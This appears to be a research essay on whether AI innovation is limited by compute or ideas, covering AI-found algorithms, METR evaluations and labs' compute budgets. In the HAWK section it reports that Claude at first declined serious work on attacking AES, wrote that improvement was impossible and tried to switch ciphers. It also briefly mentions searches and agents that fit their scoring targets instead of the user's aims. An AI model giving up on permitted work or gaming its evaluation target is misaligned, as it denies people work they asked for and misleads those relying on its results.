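Some teams should get more labour and more compute. This would help show whether extra researchers add little because compute is scarce or because they duplicate each other's work. Suppose ten times the labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute could be 0.5 with no duplicated work (λ = 1), or 2 with a lot of duplication (λ = 0.4). Teams with ten times as much of both would progress ten times as fast in the first case but only 2.5 times as fast in the second.

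The lab would also have to test the teams' methods on models much larger than any the teams could train themselves, then repeat the trial with the same budgets and an even larger target model. If teams with more research labour kept finding methods that worked, Davidson would have good evidence that judgement can make up for small experiments. If their methods failed more often as the target grew, and only teams with more compute avoided this, Erdil's view would look much stronger. Few organisations outside the leading labs have enough chips for the larger tests. Davidson and Tillman say that AI companies already hold the data needed to answer many of these questions, and argue for publishing it.

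## Whether AI systems running on more compute now produce new algorithms

AI systems can already find new algorithms, though Davidson and Erdil disagree about what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips. Some of these algorithms settle questions that experts had worked on for decades. Most are for problems in mathematics, computer science or cryptography, where a computer can often check an answer exactly and with little computation. Checking a new way to train AI takes at least one training run, so success in those fields may not carry over to AI training.

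### How inference compute becomes research

Labs use inference compute for research by running a model on the same problem repeatedly. The model proposes a candidate, such as a piece of code or a proof. A program tests it, and the model uses the result to revise the candidate or try something else. For code, the test might check that the output is right and measure how long the code takes to run. For proofs, many labs use Lean, a program that checks every logical step. More compute allows more candidates, longer reasoning about each one, or more copies of the model working in parallel.

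Without an automatic test, most of the extra candidates would be of little use. Suppose a model writes 10,000 candidates and nine of them work. An expert who needed an hour to check each one would take about five years of working days to finish.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an example of this loop, in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer writes instructions, a first version of the program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt, and a language model suggests changes. The system compiles and runs the changed programs, the evaluator scores them, and only the top-ranking correct ones go into the database for the next round. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs that differ from the leaders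 in length or complexity, which stops the search from settling too early on small variations of one idea.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers, including complex numbers, in 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. A programmer can apply the new method repeatedly by dividing a larger grid into blocks, and the reduction grows with each repetition. For grids 4,096 numbers wide, it takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The method also needs more additions, and AI chips are built around the schoolbook method, so this was more of an advance in mathematics than in AI.

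OpenAI later went much further in theory. The work needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as a power of n. That power is 3 for the schoolbook method and about 2.37 for the best method people had found. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from one of the company's unreleased models, lists a method that lowers it to 2.25. Earlier methods of this kind save work only on grids far too large for any computer.

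AlphaEvolve's less famous results did more for AI. Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has spare processing power. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to divide up the large multiplications used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

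A 1% saving on a $500 million training run is worth about $5 million, probably far more than the search itself cost. But the compute-equivalent gain is only about 1.01, because the improved code does the same calculation faster and doesn't change what the model learns.

People did much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that these users spent many months working out which goals and constraints would guide the search to valid solutions. A search can produce solutions that score well but aren't what the user wants, and users often discover the mismatch only when they see the results.

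### A fast algorithm for linear programming

Linear programming is a method for choosing the quantities that give the best total within certain limits. An oil refinery might use it to decide how much of each fuel to make from the crude oil it has. The formulas can't multiply one quantity by another, which makes the problems much easier, and companies solve huge ones every day.

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that an algorithm can solve any linear programming problem in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Size here includes the number of digits in the data. Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's method may need more arithmetic steps if the same problem has longer numbers in it. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on its steps that depends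 only on the number of quantities and constraints. Whether one exists for linear programming was the ninth of the 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale set for the 21st century.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published such an algorithm, which one of its internal models had found. Huiberts, who works on linear programming, counts this question as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI's model disproved the other, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on the same day. As a result, no version of the simplex method, a popular way of solving linear programs, can run in polynomial time if it may only move from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape. Kalai (2026), who led an open online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI also found a polynomial-time algorithm for a family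 of two-player games of chance.

People had posed the linear programming question and made progress on it. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) solved the case in which each constraint, or each quantity, has at most two non-zero entries. In *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, Natura (2026) proved that a short route to any corner always exists if the steps can leave the edges and cut across the shape. Proving that a route exists doesn't necessarily give a fast way to find it, but results like these would have given a model plenty to build on.

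It is unclear how much compute the algorithm took. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the prompts or the amount of human steering behind the Hirsch result, and no compute figure seems to be public for the linear programming result either. For a batch of results that OpenAI released in October, the average result needed about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. Harder problems can take far more compute. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, according to TechSpot's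 *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The linear programming result shows that an AI system can produce an important new algorithm, but it provides very little evidence about how many chips that takes.

### The attack on HAWK

There is much better information about an attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. An attack on such a scheme is itself an algorithm that works out the secret key.

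HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether anyone could do so. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found such a symmetry. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the intended security. Small keys were one of the scheme's main advantages.

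The discovery took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of compute at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Several copies of the model read the published research, reasoned about the mathematics and ran experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

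The attack was easy to check because anyone could run it. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. A second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 and was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct because it is still far too slow to run.

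Without a researcher's encouragement, the project might well have produced nothing with the same compute. At first Claude wouldn't work seriously on AES and wrote that improving on the existing attacks was impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems without trying, and later asked for new attacks. When Claude tried to switch to a different cipher, the researcher told it to stay with AES and find something worth publishing.

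### New results from old ideas

The HAWK attack combined tools that specialists already knew, and critics have made similar points about AI proofs. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom on an earlier OpenAI proof. He complained that such proofs often use strategies from the literature without citing them, and he doubted that the model had come up with the solution on its own.

An important discovery can rely on old ideas. The Transformer was built on attention, which was three years old, and reinforcement learning on reasoning combined even older methods. If AI systems can combine known ideas in ways nobody has tried, that may be enough to find the next learning method. But Sutskever seems to believe that the missing method needs an idea that isn't in the literature, in which case combining known ideas would not be enough.

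### Successes without failure rates

A list of successes can't establish that enough compute guarantees breakthroughs. A lab that publishes ten new algorithms might have tried 20 problems or 2,000, for a success rate of 50% or 0.5%. Anthropic described two main attacks and several smaller ones, but didn't report how many ciphers Claude had made no progress on.

OpenAI's October release is more useful because the company said how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The company considered 63% of the 372 fully solved, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Within four days of the release, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

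Leech and colleagues estimate that the compute for an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each unsuccessful problem cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result including the failures was nearly 11 times as much, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still very cheap for an answer to a major open problem.

A 9% success rate doesn't refute the guarantee, since OpenAI could have spent more on the other 91%. But repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. Suppose it has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the remaining problems and no chance on the rest. With 50 attempts at each problem, it would solve over 99% of the first half and none of the second. The published successes would look the same whether 2,000 problems were impossible for the model or none were. To test whether more compute would help, OpenAI could choose some of the failures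 at random, spend 10 and then 100 times as much compute on them, and publish how many the model solved at each level.

A small, fixed set of problems avoids some of this difficulty. In February 2026, OpenAI released its answers to all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians had drawn from their own research (OpenAI, 2026). It thought at least five answers were probably correct, and had believed another was correct until experts convinced it otherwise. Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate accurately, and OpenAI's staff interacted with the models during the attempt, but the release included the failed answers.

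### Speeding up the training of a small model

None of this shows that AI can improve its own methods of learning. The main reason for doubt is that new training methods are expensive to test. Running the HAWK attack once costs perhaps $20 on a rented server, while testing one new training method at the size of DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $5.6 million. A lab would therefore test most methods on small models, whose results can be a poor guide to how a method works on large ones.

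The NanoGPT speedrun is an inexpensive way to test whether AI systems can produce new algorithms. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips in the shortest time. They cut the record from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 2026, and a single run now costs about 50 cents. Developers of much larger models have already adopted at least one method from the contest, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters called Muon, which one of the contributors invented.

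In a study published in July 2026, METR tested six AI models on the speedrun. Each agent worked alone for up to five days, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 for its own inference and experiments. METR also interviewed two of the most successful human contributors and estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement.

The best agents reduced the training time by about 1.5% (using Claude Opus 4.8) and 1% (using GPT-5.5). People with the same $10,000 would have reduced it by about 4%. METR summarises such comparisons with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would achieve equal results. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures are very uncertain. If each 1% reduction cost people $10,000, the horizon for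 Opus 4.8 would be $14,400, and if it cost them $1,000, the horizon would be $120.

GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, but most adjusted existing settings, and no agent found anything like Muon. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two agents' ideas good enough to accept, and particularly liked a faster way of loading the data that GPT-5.5 had found. He rejected others, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish, because he thought they were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

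One of the two human contributors told METR that he had been limited by ideas rather than compute. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. This supports Sutskever's view, although compute is least likely to be scarce for a model that trains in two minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the agents might do better in a new trial.

### More compute or a better model

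The speedrun gives some of the best evidence on whether success comes from spending more on inference or from having a better model. More spending helped, but only once the model was good enough. Agents using the oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, even with more spending. Their apparent improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Agents using newer models kept improving as the budget rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar gain.

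AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions from its language models, while FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that used smaller, weaker models, typically needed millions. When AlphaEvolve's developers tried it with only a small model, it did worse on the same problems.

The search procedure that people write around the model also affects the results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The two systems had different budgets, so this doesn't show which is more efficient. But with equal budgets, CodeEvolve beat two other open systems on six of nine problems, which suggests that its procedure was better.

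A fair comparison would run an old model and a new one on the same unsolved problems, with the same search procedure, at budgets of $1,000 and $100,000 per problem. If the old model with $100,000 did as well as the new one with $1,000, inference compute could make up for a weaker model. If the old model failed at both budgets, then spending up to $100,000 per problem on inference would not be enough to make up for the weaker model.

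If the better model clearly did better, the result would show that a lab with old models can't make discoveries just by running them for longer. It still wouldn't settle how much breakthroughs depend on compute and how much on algorithmic research, because a better model is partly a product of compute. The comparison wouldn't separate the effect of a larger training run from that of the developers' ideas.

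### AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading labs also use agents for more routine work, such as writing code, finding faults and monitoring experiments. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day its human research staff worked, according to Mink's *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, which describes a report the company published in September 2026. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth.

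How long an agent runs is a poor measure of its research, since it can work for hours on a bad idea. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting up to several days. Yet people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had more compute, so the agents may not have caused the increase.

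METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at results instead of activity. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

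METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

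This is the best evidence so far that inference compute speeds up AI research at a leading lab. It applies mostly to tasks with clear answers, where automatic checks work best. It also doesn't show where the new methods came from. Progress could double in speed because Claude invents better ways to train models, or because it helps people build and test their own ideas in half the time. METR may have seen evidence on this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

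## What AI data centres are used for

OpenAI and Anthropic run their research agents on the same kinds of chips that they use to serve customers. If data centres mainly spread AI, most of those chips should be serving customers. AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power between research and customers, but leaked figures, audited accounts and stock market filings now give a fair idea. The leading labs seem to use at least half of their compute for R&D, while most of the world's AI chips are probably used for other work.

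### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D made up 74% of the total. The figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September of that year, so they include a forecast for the last three months. The inference figure also seems to leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Even if Microsoft spent another $1.8 billion on this, R&D would still have made up 58% of the total.

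Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The R&D figure comes from a press report of Anthropic's spending on training models. The inference figure is based on a reported gross margin of 40%, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Those costs were the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, and Epoch AI assumed that they were all for inference compute.

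In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that American regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's total compute spending for 2025 was about $7.4 billion, calculated from the growth rates and quarterly figures in the S-1 and its November amendment. Epoch AI's two numbers add up to $6.8 billion, so its total was about 8% too low.

The S-1 also breaks down the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Serving customers cost less than $3 billion in those six months, while revenue was $16.3 billion, so each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in more than $5 of revenue. The 2025 figures give about $1.70. Serving probably became much cheaper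 relative to what customers paid, but some of the difference may come from comparing Anthropic's own breakdown of its costs with an outside estimate.

OpenAI has moved the other way. Its 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Spending figures partly support this. Sacra, an investor research site, puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, about half of the $16 billion that news reports said it spent on cloud compute.

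OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a larger share for R&D. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development and $6 billion for the direct costs of its products. R&D took 64% of these payments, though OpenAI also rented chips from other companies. The accounts put all the direct costs of OpenAI's products at $7.5 billion, which is less than Sacra's figure for inference alone. OpenAI may therefore record some inference, perhaps for free ChatGPT users, under another heading.

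| Company and period | R&D compute ($ billion) | Inference for customers ($ billion) | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 8 | about 8 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of 8.9 | under 3 | over 50% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 95% |

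MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, published their costs when they sold shares in January 2026. R&D made up a large part of those costs, which is not surprising because a company has to pay for experiments before it has many users.

R&D's share of OpenAI's compute spending could rise again in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, and Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. If both numbers cover the same kinds of cost, inference would be only 28% of the total. But they come from different sources, and the projection may not account for how quickly OpenAI's business customers increased their use during the year.

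### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. About half of this was for short-term compute, which helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

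In the amendment it filed on 2 November, Anthropic listed about $895.4 billion of commitments to buy or lease compute and infrastructure. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months from October 2026 and about half of the total by the end of 2030. Roughly $213.8 billion is less certain because those agreements can still end before they take effect or depend on conditions such as a partner raising the money or finishing the building.

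Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of compute contracts and equipment leases in the October version and found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of them by value. It has to pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it.

Anthropic hasn't tied the commitments to customers or to research, and it has good reasons not to. It spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. If fewer customers came than it expected, it could afford to give the spare chips to researchers for a while. But that money is less than a sixth of its commitments, so it needs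 the customers in the long run.

### What R&D compute pays for

AI companies use only a small part of their R&D compute to train the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

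Denain and Wu took MiniMax's and Z.ai's total R&D spending from their stock market filings. They then estimated the number of operations in the final training run of each released model and turned it into a price:

cost = operations ÷ (top chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The assumed utilisation was about 15 to 35% for most training, and the assumed cost of a chip was $1.50 to $3 an hour.

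DeepSeek's published figures for DeepSeek-V3 allow a rough check of the formula. The final run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, much of it in 8-bit arithmetic, for which Denain and Wu use a top speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. With 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour, the formula gives 2.4 million chip-hours and $4.8 million. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours and $5.6 million, so the method is reasonably accurate when the number of operations is known.

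The number of operations used to train a model often isn't known, which makes estimates of the training cost much rougher. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the operations, so it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. The low assumptions together give a cost of $130 million, and the high ones give almost $1.2 billion. The share of MiniMax's R&D spending that went to training depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the R&D spending on Hailuo.

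Timing also adds some uncertainty, because a company pays for a model's training months before releasing it. To account for this, Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with the models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter later. Z.ai's total also leaves out R&D on hardware it owns.

These are also shares of spending, and shares of computation would differ. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, since chips sit idle while people fix mistakes or decide what to try next. If a dollar spent on a final run buys twice as many operations as a dollar spent on experiments, a final run with 10% of the money does 18% of the computation. Still, none of these problems seems large enough to make final runs the main cost at OpenAI or Z.ai.

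The result supports the view that innovation needs compute, at least at the frontier, because labs spend most of their R&D budget on finding out what to build. It doesn't show how much they learn from the last billion dollars of experiments. It also suggests that methods could spread cheaply among AI companies, since a competitor that already knows what works can skip many of the failures and should spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

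### The rest of the world's AI chips

The leading labs are not typical users of AI chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s. Because chips take time to install, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay when it estimates how many were running. A delay of one quarter gives the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation, and two quarters gives 12 million.

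OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Epoch AI calculated this from the electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI rented, which was 1.9 gigawatts, and the efficiency of the chips it probably used. That is 11% of the larger world total and 15% of the smaller one. Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026 allow the same calculation for the other large labs:

| Lab, end of 2025 | Millions of H100s (median) | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
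|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 38% | 51% |

Epoch AI concluded in May that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. That seems right if new chips are in use within a few months, but if it takes two quarters, the labs' share is about half. The figures also exclude inference that companies such as Microsoft run for their own customers on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI thinks this could add up to another 5%.

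Nobody has a full account of the remainder. Google, which owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, has said that roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Google Cloud rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that about half of Meta's compute went to recommendation systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see on services like Instagram. Other uses include open models, the work of smaller language-model companies, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

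Recommendation systems are one way AI has spread with few people noticing. Instagram's feed now relies on large Transformers, a design that Google's researchers tested on eight chips and that today uses a large share of Meta's chips. Cloud services are harder to classify as either spreading AI or advancing it. Google Cloud's customers include Anthropic, for example, and a biology company that rents chips could be running an old model or training a new one.

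If all five labs spent between half and two-thirds of their compute on R&D, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done in 2025, that R&D took roughly a fifth to a third of the world's AI compute. Including research by smaller companies and cloud customers would raise that share, perhaps by a lot. Even so, most of the world's AI compute probably went to using AI, which is consistent with Deloitte's forecast that inference would take about two-thirds in 2026.

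The claim that data centres mainly serve diffusion is probably true of AI data centres as a whole, if "mainly" means most of the compute, but it was not true of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic used. A government that helps to build a data centre for one of these companies may be paying for more research than it realises.

### How the balance is changing

The labs' share of the world's compute seems to be growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they still used half of their compute for R&D by then, that R&D would take up about 40% of all AI compute.

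Epoch AI doesn't expect AI labs' compute to keep growing fourfold a year for long without very large changes in the economy. Once the labs use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. To keep up fourfold growth, companies would then have to more than double their spending on chips and data centres every year.

The amount of work each chip can do is also changing. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations per second, had grown 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running models that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program. For the 4.6-fold figure, Epoch AI combined data on chip sales with its own index of inference performance.

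Inference capacity can grow faster than arithmetic capacity because a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching data. For each new token, it must read the model's parameters and its stored information about the earlier text, which can be very long when an agent has worked for hours. Faster memory and better connections between chips can therefore speed up an agent even if the chips do no more arithmetic per second. Going by Epoch AI's two numbers, each unit of 8-bit computing capacity could do about 77% more agentic work than a year earlier.

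This measures what the chips could do if companies used them for agents, and it would be the same if every lab moved all its chips from customers to research. It helps AI spread because the same chips can serve more people, but it doesn't show that a growing share of chips serves them. That share could even fall. Suppose half of all compute went to running agents for customers, and the amount of work those customers wanted grew 2.6-fold in a year. That work would then need only 28% of the compute, and labs could use the rest for research. In practice, customers have wanted much more than that. Demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

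### Where research and customer service overlap

In all these figures, R&D compute counts as innovation and inference as diffusion, which is only roughly right. R&D compute includes a lot of ordinary product work. The OpenAI models whose training Epoch AI counted for 2024 included GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, and updates that added web search and image generation. Training a cheaper model may do more to spread AI than to advance it. No lab publishes how much of its R&D compute goes to testing new learning methods, and the share could be small.

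Research also uses a great deal of inference. Generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer, and so does writing synthetic data. A lab's accountants would probably count all this as R&D, but much of it would count as inference if chip use were classified by the kind of computation. Forecasts of inference compute may therefore include a good deal of research.

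The labs' own agents make this problem larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, but it has already made inference a normal research expense. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If the plan works, a growing part of Anthropic's inference will be research.

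Customers also pay for some research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion on inference. That left $2 billion for staff, marketing and research, which cost far more than that. OpenAI's costs for the whole year were $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion, so investors paid for most of its research.

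Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 covered its entire compute bill, including compute for R&D, and left $7.4 billion for staff and other costs. In 2025, its revenue was about $2.8 billion less than its spending on compute. Without customers, Anthropic would have had to raise more money or run fewer experiments. Revenue from a data centre that only answers customers' questions can therefore fund more research elsewhere, as long as customers pay more than it costs to serve them.

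## Whether computing capacity is what limits adoption

Most of the world's AI chips probably serve users, but building more chips will speed up adoption only if a shortage of computing power is holding it back. A shortage in 2026 mostly affected people who already used AI heavily. For everyone else, the main obstacles seem to be inside the organisations they work for.

### How many people and firms use AI

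The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in any of their functions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, puts the latest figure at 25.0% of workplaces. On this measure, a bakery whose owner writes adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a software company whose programmers all use agents. Lichtenberg writes that "another 28.2%" expect to use AI within six months, but 28.2% is probably the total expected by then, including current users, since the forecast six months earlier was only 22.7%.

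Surveys of workers give higher figures. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports results for American employees in August 2026, and Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, asked workers that summer how many hours AI saved them. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people around the world, most of them executives, about AI's effect on profits, and Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The state of AI in 2026*.

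| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces using AI in any function | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US employees using AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees using it a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup |
| US employees using it daily | 16% | Gallup |
| US workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week | 9% | Lazer and colleagues |
| McKinsey respondents reporting any effect on operating profit | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
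| McKinsey respondents reporting a large effect (at least 5% of profit) | 6% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

Almost nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, compared with one in four workplaces in the Census figures. Much of the difference is due to size, as over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, while most American workplaces are small. The share of respondents reporting an effect on profit hadn't changed in a year, even though more organisations were using AI across the whole business.

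AI use is common but often shallow. Even frequent users mostly report no change in how much they collaborate (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

### The shortage of chips in 2026

Rents for older chips are probably the clearest sign of a shortage, because a chip normally gets cheaper to rent once better ones come out. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each H800 in 2024. But in November 2026, according to Parekh, an H200, a better chip of the same generation, rented for about $6.53 an hour.

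Small AI companies had particular trouble renting chips for short periods. The Chinese news service 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis, which found that the market for contracts of less than three years was almost frozen for most of the year. Large labs and cloud companies, which could borrow more easily, had taken nearly all the new capacity on contracts of up to five years. Even Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in October, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).

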